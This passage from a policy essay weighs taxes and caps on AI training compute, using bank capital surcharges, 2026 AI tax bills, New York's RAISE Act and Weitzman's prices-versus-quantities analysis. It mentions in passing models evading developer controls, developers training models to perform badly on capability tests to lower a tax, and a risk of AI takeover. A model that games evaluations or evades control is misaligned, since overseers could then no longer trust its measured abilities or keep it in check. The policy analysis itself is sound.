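The larger change in the 2026 proposal is meant to keep a bank from being scored as more dangerous just because the economy has grown. Method 2 converts dollars into points at fixed rates, so a bank's score rises when the economy grows or prices go up. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American GSIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores, which depend on each bank's share of a global total, fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve proposes to divide most of the conversion rates by 1.2 and then lower them each year in line with the growth of the American economy. It would also reduce the weight of short-term funding from about 30% of the score to 20%.

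Together, the changes would lower the average surcharge by 0.4 percentage points and the total by $23 billion, or 10%. Other ways to adjust for growth would reduce the total by 2.4% (using the latest global totals), 18% (using consumer prices) or 22% (using the growth of the original reference banks). These figures differ because they adjust for growth differently, not because of disagreement about the odds or cost of a crisis. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that lower surcharges could make crises more likely and more severe, though they could also let banks lend more. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue that the proposal corrects only part of the effect of economic growth in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by a lobby group for the largest banks. The public could comment until 18 June 2026.

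### A reference developer for AI

An AI regulator could choose a reference developer whose models she already allows on the market without special precautions. Suppose the worst accident with such a model would cost $100 billion, compared with $10 trillion for the example training run. The damage ratio is 100, so the run may add a probability of disaster at most a hundredth of the reference model's. That limit is 1 in 100,000 if the reference model's probability is 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 10 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Experts who disagree about the reference model's probability can still agree that the larger run must be at least a hundred times less likely to end in disaster.

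To check whether a developer meets that standard, the regulator needs an equivalent of capital. Capital is easy to count and absorbs losses whatever their cause. AI safeguards are more specialised, and one that prevents theft of a model doesn't help if the model evades its developer's controls. But suppose that spending on a mix of safeguards reduces the danger as steadily as capital does, so that each halving of the probability costs the same amount. Reducing the probability to a hundredth of its original level takes about 6.6 halvings, which would cost about $66 million at $10 million per halving, or about $660 million at $100 million per halving.

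The regulator would need a substitute for the record of bank returns. She could require developers to report every safeguard failure, how serious it was and what other safeguards they had, and add the results of staged attacks on their models. With enough cases, she could fit a curve like the Federal Reserve's. But the Federal Reserve had observed losses about as rare as the ones it wanted banks to survive. The AI regulator would have to extend her curve from small incidents to a $10 trillion loss that has never occurred, and from failures that happen every month to events with odds of 1 in 10 million. The curve would be useless if catastrophes come about in a different way from small incidents.

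She should also keep the reference fixed, for example by naming a particular older model with a good safety record. If she scored each developer by its share of the industry, all of them could become ten times more dangerous without any change in their scores. The Federal Reserve has a reason to adjust its scores for growth, since a larger economy can more easily absorb the failure of a bank of a given size, but growth in the AI industry doesn't make people better able to survive a dangerous model.

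The score would need indicators of potential damage, such as the number of users, access to power grids or laboratories, and training compute. Yearly averages would work for the number of users, as they would for a bank's derivatives, but not for a training run, which happens once. A developer could also split a large run into two smaller ones to stay below a threshold, so the regulator would have to add up all the computation that went into a model, whenever it took place.

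## A tax on training compute

Training compute is the easiest thing for a regulator to tax before experts agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain its appeal to lawmakers in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. No developer can train a model without compute. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and an auditor can verify it afterwards. The largest training runs cost millions of dollars and need specialised chips, so a rule that applies only above a high threshold spares universities and small companies. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, though capabilities occasionally jump unexpectedly.

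Governments already use compute to decide which developers have legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also includes a threshold. Neither puts a price on compute. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because it doesn't capture every risk or show precisely how harmful a model might be. A tax needs a more accurate measure of risk than a filter does, because the amount of compute determines the size of the bill.

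For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the three levies in the running example come to 1 cent, $1 and $100 per 10^18 FLOP. The version of California's SB 1047 that the legislature passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. If a run of that size costs about $100 million, the lowest levy adds 1% to the cost, the middle one doubles it and the highest raises it about a hundredfold.

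### Taxes aimed at the danger

Sammet and Wale designed a tax to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they consider an existential risk. They wrote the proposal for a hackathon and posted it online for comment. A flat charge per byte of training data would be too crude, they argue, because it would hit harmless work such as counting the most common words on the internet. They therefore also take into account the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model that training sets. In the simplest version,

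fee = rate × parameters × bytes of training data

They set the rate so that ChatGPT, which by their figures had 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, would owe $1 billion, 200 times their estimate of what the training run cost. To calculate the tax, they multiply a model's parameters by the bytes of its training data and charge $1.27 for every 10^16 of the result. A small model that detects skin cancer in photographs would owe very little.

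This is close to a tax on compute, although Sammet and Wale call it a data tax. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data, so the fee and the compute rise together.

The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, also wants to tax training runs, but at a rate that rises with their size. This would push developers towards smaller models for everyday work. Sammet and Wale considered a steeper fee and preferred a proportional one. Suppose officials believe that AGI needs a certain number of parameters and set the fee for a model of that size at $1 trillion. If someone then finds a way to build AGI with half as many, a proportional fee is still $500 billion, which nobody can afford. A very steep fee might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million. A steep fee spares more harmless models,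 but only if officials know in advance which size is dangerous.

A proportional fee also gives developers no reason to split a training run. Ten steps with one terabyte each incur the same fee as one step with ten terabytes. If the fee rose with the square of the data, and officials charged for each step separately, splitting the run this way would cut the bill by 90%. Sammet and Wale also anticipate that a developer might change one parameter in an old model and call it new, so they would count a model as new only if its training started from random or constant values.

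A commenter on the proposal argued that the first company to train a new generation of AI advances what the whole field can do, while later companies that train similar models add much less risk. Suppose 100 runs use the same amount of compute. The first adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and each of the other 99 adds a 1 in 10 million chance. A tax on compute has to charge every run the same amount, which is about $101 million if the tax equals the average expected harm. The first developer then pays about a hundredth of the expected harm from its run, and each of the others pays about a hundred times the expected harm from theirs.

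The commenter suggested taxing only models with at least, say, 30% as many parameters as the most advanced one, in proportion to how far they exceed that line. This would target the leaders better. But the line would move up as the leaders advanced, so a model taxed heavily one year would be exempt a few years later, even if it were no safer. Later models can also be dangerous if a careless company trains them, and the leader may be hurrying to avoid being overtaken.

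### The taxes proposed in 2026

Most AI taxes that politicians discussed in 2026 were unrelated to catastrophe. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who said the idea of a compute tax had gone from "very select circles" to the mainstream within months. The economist Simon Johnson called it a sensible way to slow automation. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes several plans in Congress, and Faivre and Cen describe state measures.

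| Who proposed it | What they would tax | Main aim | Status | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yang | Computing power | Slower automation, revenue | Public campaign | Albrecht |
| Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Jobs | House bill, introduced by 1 September 2026 | Osmonbekov |
| Senator Wyden | Data centres | Affected communities, displaced workers | Proposal | Osmonbekov |
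| Senator Warren | AI companies, partly by energy use | Investment in workers | Proposal | Osmonbekov |
| Senator Sanders | 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, in shares | Public ownership | Senate bill, introduced | Osmonbekov; Faivre and Cen |
| Virginia lawmakers | Electricity used by data centres | Social costs of data centres | Approved by the lawmakers | Faivre and Cen |

The rates in the House bill apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise if unemployment goes higher. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts a much longer list of taxes by what they would fall on, from computer chips to layoffs. The purposes in its summary include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and limiting the power of large companies, but not preventing a catastrophe.

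These aims call for different tax rates. A tax meant to fund childcare has to raise money, but a levy on dangerous training runs may work best if it deters them all and raises nothing. Under the House bill, the developer of a harmless chatbot with $10 billion a year in token sales would owe at least $200 million a year, while the developer of a dangerous model used only for internal research might owe nothing. An electricity tax encourages developers to buy more efficient chips, which does not make the models safer.

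A tax on use can even encourage larger models. Thezvi made this point about a proposal to charge a fixed amount each time a program calls a language model. If the charge is 1 cent and a small model needs ten calls to do what a large one does in one, the tax is 10 cents with the small model and 1 cent with the large one. The charge in the House bill is a percentage of the price, so it avoids this problem.

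In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage tax on tokens sold to final users, with sales between businesses exempt. They rate taxes on tokens and on FLOP as equally easy to audit but consider the FLOP tax a greater threat to innovation. Taxing AI where people use it makes sense for their concerns, which are unemployment and lost tax revenue. Someone worried about what a model might do during training or before release would want to tax it earlier.

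### What an imperfect base costs

Compute is an imperfect proxy for harm, so a tax on it will charge some runs too much and others too little. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel, Sallee and van Benthem, 2020) shows how to measure the resulting loss. The method uses data on the true harm from each activity to fit the straight line that best predicts harm from the proxy. The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in harm that the line explains. If the effects are linear, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's gain that a tax on the proxy achieves. With a single proxy, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 yields a quarter of the gain.

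This example has six kinds of training run, three with low compute and three with high compute. As in the carbon example, each additional run of a given kind is worth $2 million less to developers than the one before. The loss from a wrong charge is then the squared error in the charge divided by $4 million.

| Kind of run | Compute | Expected harm per run | Same charge for all | Charge based on compute |
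|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | $70 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| B | Low | $40 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| C | Low | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| D, E and F | High | $60 million each | $50 million | $60 million |
| Total loss from wrong charges | | | $600 million | $450 million |

The correlation between compute and harm is 0.5. An ideal levy would charge each kind for its own harm and save the whole $600 million, while the tax on compute saves a quarter of that, $150 million. The compute tax charges D, E and F the right amount, but it charges A, the most harmful kind, less than the uniform charge did.

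The gain in this calculation is the improvement over the best uniform charge. With no charge, the loss would be $4.35 billion, so most of the benefit comes from getting the average right. A regulator of AI doesn't know the average, which could be $1 million or $10 billion. She could use a proxy perfectly correlated with harm to decide which runs to charge more than others, but not how much to charge for any of them.

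The R² rule also fails when one run accounts for nearly all the risk. Suppose each of 100 runs is worth $200 million to its developer, and one run adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe while each of the others adds 1 in 10 million. If the runs are grouped by compute into the ten largest and the other 90, and the dangerous run is among the ten, R² is only about 9%. But the average expected harm among those ten is about $1 billion per run, and a charge of that size stops them all. Society loses nine nearly harmless runs worth about $1.8 billion in total and avoids $10 billion of expected harm from the dangerous one. The net gain is more than 80% of what an ideal levy would achieve. In this case the tax works like the filter that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. If the dangerous run is among the 90 smaller ones, however, the same charge stops ten nearly harmless runs and misses the dangerous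 one.

Nobody can run this regression for AI catastrophe because there are no data on harm. A regulator could instead measure how well compute predicts scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Even if the R² were high, the regulator still wouldn't know whether those scores predict catastrophes.

### How well compute tracks ability

Compute now looks like a weaker guide to a model's ability than it once did. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released at the end of 2024. This estimate applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token to the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report. A tax of $1 per 10^18 operations would have cost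 Meta $38 million and DeepSeek $3.3 million.

A company's newer model can also take less compute to train than its older one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where it could improve a smaller model with less compute.

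Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one, weakens the link further. In its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. Extensive trial-and-error training raised its score on a mathematics contest to 47%. Training it on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, raised the score to 72.6%. The second method takes less additional computation because most of the computation went into R1, and a tax that counts only a model's own training would not charge the smaller model for R1's share.

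Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it do more computation when people use it. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then made the model keep reasoning when it was about to stop, which raised its score on the same contest from 50% to 57%. A training tax of $1 per 10^18 operations would come to at most about $25 for those 26 minutes and would not apply to the extra computation during use.

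Mathematics scores don't measure danger, and compute can still be a useful measure despite these results. Methods that make a small run more efficient often help a large one too, so the largest runs at any given time may still produce the most capable models. Distillation also needs a strong model to copy, and a tax could cover the run that produced it. Compute is therefore probably more useful for ranking models trained in the same year than for comparing models trained several years apart.

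The rate therefore has to rise as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that compute halves every year, a levy of $100 million on a model with that ability falls to $12.5 million after three years. Pistillo and colleagues want a procedure for updating compute thresholds for the same reason. The regulator could raise the rate eightfold, but she would have to keep measuring models' abilities to know that eightfold was the right increase.

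A tax on compute would also give developers a reason to find ways to do more with less compute. At the highest rate in the example, a developer who halved the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would save $5 billion in tax. A carbon tax creates a similar incentive, which is welcome because less carbon does less damage. With AI, however, a more efficient method may produce the same dangerous ability at a lower price, and anyone can use the method once it is public.

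### Other things to charge for

A regulator could instead tax something closer to a model's capabilities than training compute is, or a figure that accountants already record. Each option would give developers a different way to avoid the tax, just as charges based on year-end figures led banks to shrink their balance sheets in December.

| Base | Advantage over training compute | Main weakness | How a developer could avoid it |
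|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better methods) | Charges efficient training for the ability it produces | Nobody agrees on the adjustment | Keep new methods secret |
| Revenue | Already in company accounts | Charges popular models, dangerous or not | Keep the model for internal use, or book sales through a foreign affiliate |
| Research spending | Includes work on better methods | Taxes safety research too | Label research as something else, or buy it from another company |
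| Measured capability | Closest to what people fear | Tests can miss abilities | Train the model to do badly on the tests |

Taxing effective compute would correct the comparison between DeepSeek and Meta. If DeepSeek's methods were 12 times as efficient as Meta's, its 3.3 × 10^24 operations would count as about 4 × 10^25, and the two companies would pay nearly the same. But someone has to determine that efficiency factor. DeepSeek published its methods, while most leading American developers treat theirs as trade secrets. An inspector could infer the factor by testing the finished model, but might as well then base the tax on the test results.

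Revenue is easy to audit within one country, but Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by moving intangible assets to affiliates in places with low rates. The House bill tries to prevent this by also taxing some transactions between affiliated companies. Profit would be an even worse tax base. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

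A levy on research spending would apply to a developer that saves on compute by hiring more researchers, but it would also charge a company more for employing people to test its safeguards. Officials could exempt safety research, though every developer would then have a reason to describe its other work as safety research. Tokens are an inconsistent measure because their number depends on how a company's software divides up text and on the language people write in, so the same answer can contain more tokens in one model than in another.

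Measured capability comes closest to what an expert would consider when estimating the danger. But if the tax depends on capability, a developer learns what it owes only after training, when it has already spent most of its money and may have created the danger. The regulator can bill for compute before the run begins. She could combine the two by charging for compute in advance and refunding part of the charge if the finished model passes safety tests. Faivre and Cen mention such credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks, and warn that they make a tax harder to enforce and easier to game.

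### New York's assessments

New York has gone further than these proposals by including a charge on some AI developers in a law about catastrophic risk, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that the charge applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million, including affiliates. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

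The money pays for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) has the department charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The legislature did not specify how to calculate the shares, which could depend on revenue, the number of models or the number of companies. A company that fails to pay can owe the missed amount plus an equal penalty.

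Suppose the office costs $10 million a year, the most that Congress provided for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 budget. If five companies share the cost equally, each pays $2 million. For a possible loss of $10 trillion, a Pigouvian levy of $2 million would correspond to an added probability of 1 in 5 million. But the $2 million is only a share of the office's expenses, such as staff and rent. If all five companies became a hundred times more dangerous and the office's spending didn't change, each would still pay $2 million. If one company stopped training large models and dropped out, the other four would pay $2.5 million each, even though the total danger had fallen.

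With equal shares, a company that already pays owes nothing extra for another training run, however risky. If shares were based on compute, each run would increase the company's share, but the total would still be $10 million. At the middle rate in the running example, a company would owe $100 million for a single run of 10^26 FLOP.

The lawmakers considered the size of the danger in other parts of the law. The text published by the New York State Senate includes a finding that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have to assess and report such risks, but the results don't affect what they pay. Officials therefore don't have to estimate any probability, and the payments fund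 staff to read the reports. Faivre and Cen see funding for oversight as a good reason in itself for an AI tax, which they compare to the fees that tobacco companies pay for their own regulation.

New York's rules also show how a legal definition can handle some of the problems with compute. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's output, is harder to handle. Jones Walker reports that the act also covered such models when the governor signed it in December 2025, but in DWT's account of the amended law, the definition depends only on the number of operations.

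### Public benefits, lost innovation and relocation

Albrecht's main objection to a compute tax is that computing power is an input to almost everything else. A tax on it raises the price of drug discovery, weather forecasts and fraud detection, for example. A well-known result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees implies that a government in need of revenue should tax what consumers buy rather than the inputs to production.

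Diamond and Mirrlees's result is a strong argument against taxing compute to fund public services. It is much weaker against a levy on harm, because it assumes that producers pay for any damage they do to others. Coal is also an input, and economists who accept the result still favour a tax on its carbon. The result does support a narrow tax base. A tax on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not apply to a weather service's own forecasts, though the service might pay slightly more to use a large company's model.

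Albrecht also argues that the right tax on compute may be negative. Companies that make or use more chips learn how to do it more cheaply, and others benefit from what they learn. A general-purpose technology such as electricity also leads to inventions that its producers never profit from. On Pigou's reasoning, the correct charge is the harm to others minus the benefit to them. If each training run brings the public an extra $50 million, the three levies in the example become a subsidy of $49 million, a charge of $50 million and a charge of $9.95 billion. Experts who disagree about the odds would then also disagree about whether to tax or subsidize training.

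Albrecht doubts that anyone can measure such benefits well enough to set a subsidy, and he is equally sceptical about estimates of the harm. One answer is to handle benefits and harm separately. A government that wants more medicines can fund drug research directly, including the compute for it, and still charge for the danger of the largest training runs. This works as long as the benefits don't depend on the most dangerous models.

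*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that a tax would hurt growth by slowing the adoption of AI, above all by small firms. American labour productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but official projections put growth at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, and ITIF expects AI to help close that gap. The effect of a tax depends on its size. If a model earns $10 billion over its lifetime, a $100 million levy on its training adds about 1% to the price of using it. A $10 billion levy would double the price or, more likely, stop the developer from building the model.

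Both critics warn that a tax in one country would move training runs to other countries. Albrecht mentions Canada and the Gulf states, and ITIF reports that companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for new data centres. Relocation is a more serious problem for a levy on catastrophe risk than for a tax on local harm. If a data centre leaves Virginia, its neighbours no longer compete with it for electricity, but a catastrophe that starts elsewhere could still reach them.

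In the carbon section's example, a levy of $100 million per run reduces the number of runs from 100 to 50. If half of the other 50 move abroad instead of being cancelled, the world has only 25 fewer runs. If the runs that move are also twice as dangerous, because the new host country enforces fewer precautions, the levy doesn't reduce the total danger.

One supporter, commenting on Sammet and Wale's proposal, thought compute would be easier to police than carbon because it is concentrated in a few data centres. Sammet and Wale suggest monitoring the tax through an international body modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, but that body would need the agreement of the countries that would gain most from staying out.

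A government can also charge for access to its market, wherever the model was trained. The RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, even if the companies are based elsewhere. Thezvi argues that if officials find a powerful model in use, they can ask whether its developer paid the tax. A company that trains in the Gulf and sells in America would then owe as much as one that trains in Virginia. But a company that trains abroad and never offers its model to American customers would owe nothing, even if the model put Americans in just as much danger.

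## Capping compute instead of taxing it

A regulator who cannot settle on a tax rate could limit compute directly. If she knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, the choice would hardly matter. In the carbon section's example, a levy of $100 million per run and a cap of 50 runs both result in 50 runs. But if training is more profitable than she expected, developers will do more than 50 runs under the levy and still only 50 under the cap. In 2026, several plans to slow AI called for caps on compute.

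### The slowdown plans of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Pacing means choosing how fast AI develops instead of halting it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew how pacing would work. The most detailed answers come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

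AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the government. The simplest is a pause, during which companies may use their compute only to serve customers. Under the second, each company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Of the other two, one limits the use of new models in AI research and the other limits the risk itself.

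A regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results of the work that counts towards the 25%. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%. Companies could also cheat on the 70% by having an outside firm use their models to generate training data and then buying that data, so they would have to stop buying such data.

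Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies first report how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking the reports. A cap on the share used for research into more capable models would follow. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such audits, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. On their website for the plan, Larsen and Dean concede that simple logs would not withstand determined cheating, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could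 be using 21% for the capped research.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make safety rules compulsory. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), one of his proposed rules would keep a new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days.

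| What the rule limits | Limit | Who checks | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for anything except serving customers | None allowed | Government or auditors | AI Futures Project |
| Compute for making models more capable | 5% of a company's total | Auditors inside the company | AI Futures Project |
| Compute for making models more capable | 15% of a company's total | Independent auditor | Larsen and Dean |
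| New models in AI research | Nine-month wait | Auditors who inspect what the models do | AI Futures Project |
| New models in AI research | Wait of 60 to 90 days | An agency, which could extend it | Freedom Bunker |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 1% a month per company | Outside risk assessors | AI Futures Project |

The percentage caps let the permitted amount of compute grow with a company's total. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts out spending 66% of its compute on making models more capable. A 15% cap would cut that compute by more than three quarters, but if the company's total doubled every year, it would return to the old amount in a little over two years. A cap on the number of operations weakens as methods improve, just as a fixed tax on compute does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that methods improve about 3.5-fold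 a year, so after two years a run of 10^26 operations would achieve what takes about 12 × 10^26 today. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure what models can do and adjust the percentage caps accordingly.

The group prefers the risk limit in principle, but that limit requires the estimate that experts disagree about most. For a $10 trillion loss, a Pigouvian levy on a 1% monthly risk would be $100 billion a month. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and a half, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. The group accepts such a high limit because, in its illustration, racing ahead would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. It also admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes. A rule based on compute share leaves less room for either kind of manipulation.

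None of these rules would bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts those companies six to seven months behind American companies, and 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so ChinaTalk expects compute limits to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so a purely domestic cap can probably provide about a year of extra time.

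### Weitzman's comparison

In 1974 Martin Weitzman, who later proved the dismal theorem, worked out when a cap does better than a tax. His argument is easiest to follow with straight lines. Measure compute in units, each large enough for one big training run. After developers have used q units, the next unit is worth

a + u − cq

to them, and does harm of

h + dq

to everyone else. Here c is the slope of private value, the amount by which each unit is worth less than the one before, and d is the slope of harm, the amount by which each unit does more harm than the one before. The regulator knows everything except u, a surprise in what compute is worth. On average u is zero, and its variance is σ².

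The best amount of compute is (a + u − h)/(c + d), where the benefit of one more unit equals the harm it does. The regulator doesn't know u, so she sets the cap at (a − h)/(c + d), which differs from the best amount by u/(c + d).

If she chooses a tax instead, she sets it equal to the harm of the next unit at that same amount. Developers do know u, and they keep adding compute until the next unit is worth only the tax to them. This takes them u/c units past the amount she planned. The best amount has moved by only u/(c + d), so they miss it by the difference, du/(c(c + d)).

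For every unit of distance from the best amount, the gap between value and harm widens by c + d. The loss from a miss is therefore half of c + d times the square of the miss, which gives

loss under the cap = u² / (2(c + d))

loss under the tax = d²u² / (2c²(c + d))

Subtracting the second from the first, and replacing u² with its average σ², gives Weitzman's result:

advantage of the tax = σ²(c − d) / (2c²)

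The tax is better when c is larger than d, and the cap is better when d is larger. Suppose c is $2 million, as in the carbon example, and u is equally likely to be plus or minus $2 million, so σ² is 4. The table shows the losses in millions of dollars for two slopes of harm.

| Slope of harm (d) | Cap misses by | Loss under cap | Tax misses by | Loss under tax | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
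| 1 | 0.67 units | 0.67 | 0.33 units | 0.17 | Tax, by 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 units | 0.25 | 0.75 units | 2.25 | Cap, by 2 |

These amounts are small because the surprise is small. If the surprise were plus or minus $20 million, the tax would be better by $50 million in the first case, and the cap would be better by $200 million in the second.

A tax lets developers act on what they know about the value of compute, which helps as long as a few extra units do little extra harm. Hill (2024) explains in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* that this is why most economists prefer a carbon tax to permits. Warming depends on the carbon accumulated over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the harm from the next tonne, and d is close to zero.

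### Why doubt about harm doesn't settle it

The surprise in Weitzman's formula is about what compute is worth to developers, whereas experts on AI disagree about the harm. That disagreement on its own favours neither a tax nor a cap. Suppose each unit of compute does e more harm than the regulator expects. Nobody knows e when the runs take place, so it doesn't change how much compute developers use under either instrument. If e is unrelated to u, it adds the same average loss to both. With c at 2, d at 1 and e at plus or minus $30 million, the extra loss is $150 million under either instrument, and the tax is still better by $0.5 million. Experts who disagree about the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 10,000 can therefore agree on whether to use a tax or a cap, though they will still disagree about how high to set it.

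The economist Robert Stavins (1996) examined an exception, which arises when the two surprises tend to occur together. The formula then becomes

advantage of the tax = σ²(c − d) / (2c²) − (covariance of u and e) / c

In the example with d at 1, suppose harm is $1 million higher than expected whenever compute is worth $2 million more than expected, and $1 million lower whenever it is worth $2 million less. The covariance is then 2, and the cap does better by $0.5 million, whereas the tax did better by $0.5 million before. If harm is instead low whenever value is high, the covariance is −2 and the tax does better by $1.5 million.

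Both patterns are possible in AI. If an unexpected jump in ability makes compute both more profitable and more dangerous, a tax lets developers buy more of it when it does the most harm. If customers pay more for models that reliably follow instructions, the most profitable models may also be the safest. The first pattern seems more likely for the largest runs, because some of the abilities companies would pay most for, such as doing research without supervision, are ones experts fear.

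### Does AI have a threshold?

The strongest reason for a cap would be a threshold near which harm rises steeply, since d would then be very large. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that AI catastrophe fits this description because it either happens or doesn't. But Weitzman's formula depends on how expected harm changes with the amount of compute, and an all-or-nothing outcome doesn't imply that expected harm changes suddenly. A smoker, for example, either gets lung cancer or doesn't, but the risk rises gradually with the number of cigarettes.

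Self-improvement is a better argument for a cap. The AI Futures Project wants strict limits by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. From then on, each model could speed up work on the next, so a little more compute might lead to a much more dangerous system. Limited oversight could also create a threshold, because if a regulator's staff can examine only 50 models a year, any beyond that would go on sale unexamined.

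The main argument against relying on a threshold is that nobody knows where it is. Suppose crossing it does $10 billion of expected harm, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 units of compute. Before any of that compute is used, each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold, so each does $100 million of expected harm. Because expected harm is the same for every unit, d is zero and the formula favours a tax. If the regulator knew that the threshold lay between the 50th unit and the 60th, each of those ten units would do $1 billion of expected harm and the earlier ones none, so she should set a cap at 50. A threshold therefore supports a cap only if she knows roughly where it is. Tests that detect when models are getting close to it would help.

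A temporary cap can also speed up the approach to a threshold. Chips and methods keep improving while a cap on training runs is in force, so developers can make a large jump when it ends. Felipecalerof calls this stored progress an overhang and argues that a six-month pause might gain no time in the period when safety work is most useful. A cap that rises slowly throughout that period would do better. A tax lets developers use some of the progress as it builds up, because they become willing to pay more as the potential gains grow, but for the same reason it slows them less and less.

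### When the regulator has no single set of odds

Weitzman assumed the regulator could assign probabilities to what she didn't know. Hill's regulator faces deep uncertainty, so she considers a set of probability distributions. She calculates a policy's expected total cost under each one and judges the policy by the highest of these costs. This is the same as using ordinary expected cost if the set contains only one distribution, and the same as the maximin strategy Tokson favours if it contains every possible distribution.

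Hill, writing about carbon, assumes that each further cut in emissions costs more than the last and that each further tonne emitted does more damage. Firms know their own costs and cut emissions until the next cut would cost more than the tax. The regulator knows only upper and lower limits on those costs and on how steeply they rise. The AI equivalent of a cut is a training run that a developer gives up, and the cost of giving it up is the run's value to the developer.

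Under these assumptions, the best permit scheme is never worse than the best tax, however little the regulator knows about the damage. A sufficient condition for it to be strictly better is

d > cm / (c − m)

where c is the slope of the next cut's cost when costs are as high as they could be, and m is the lowest slope that the regulator can't rule out. With c at 2 and m at 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.67. Permits then win if d is 1, although Weitzman's formula favours a tax for the same c and d. If she knows only that costs rise, m is zero and the condition always holds.

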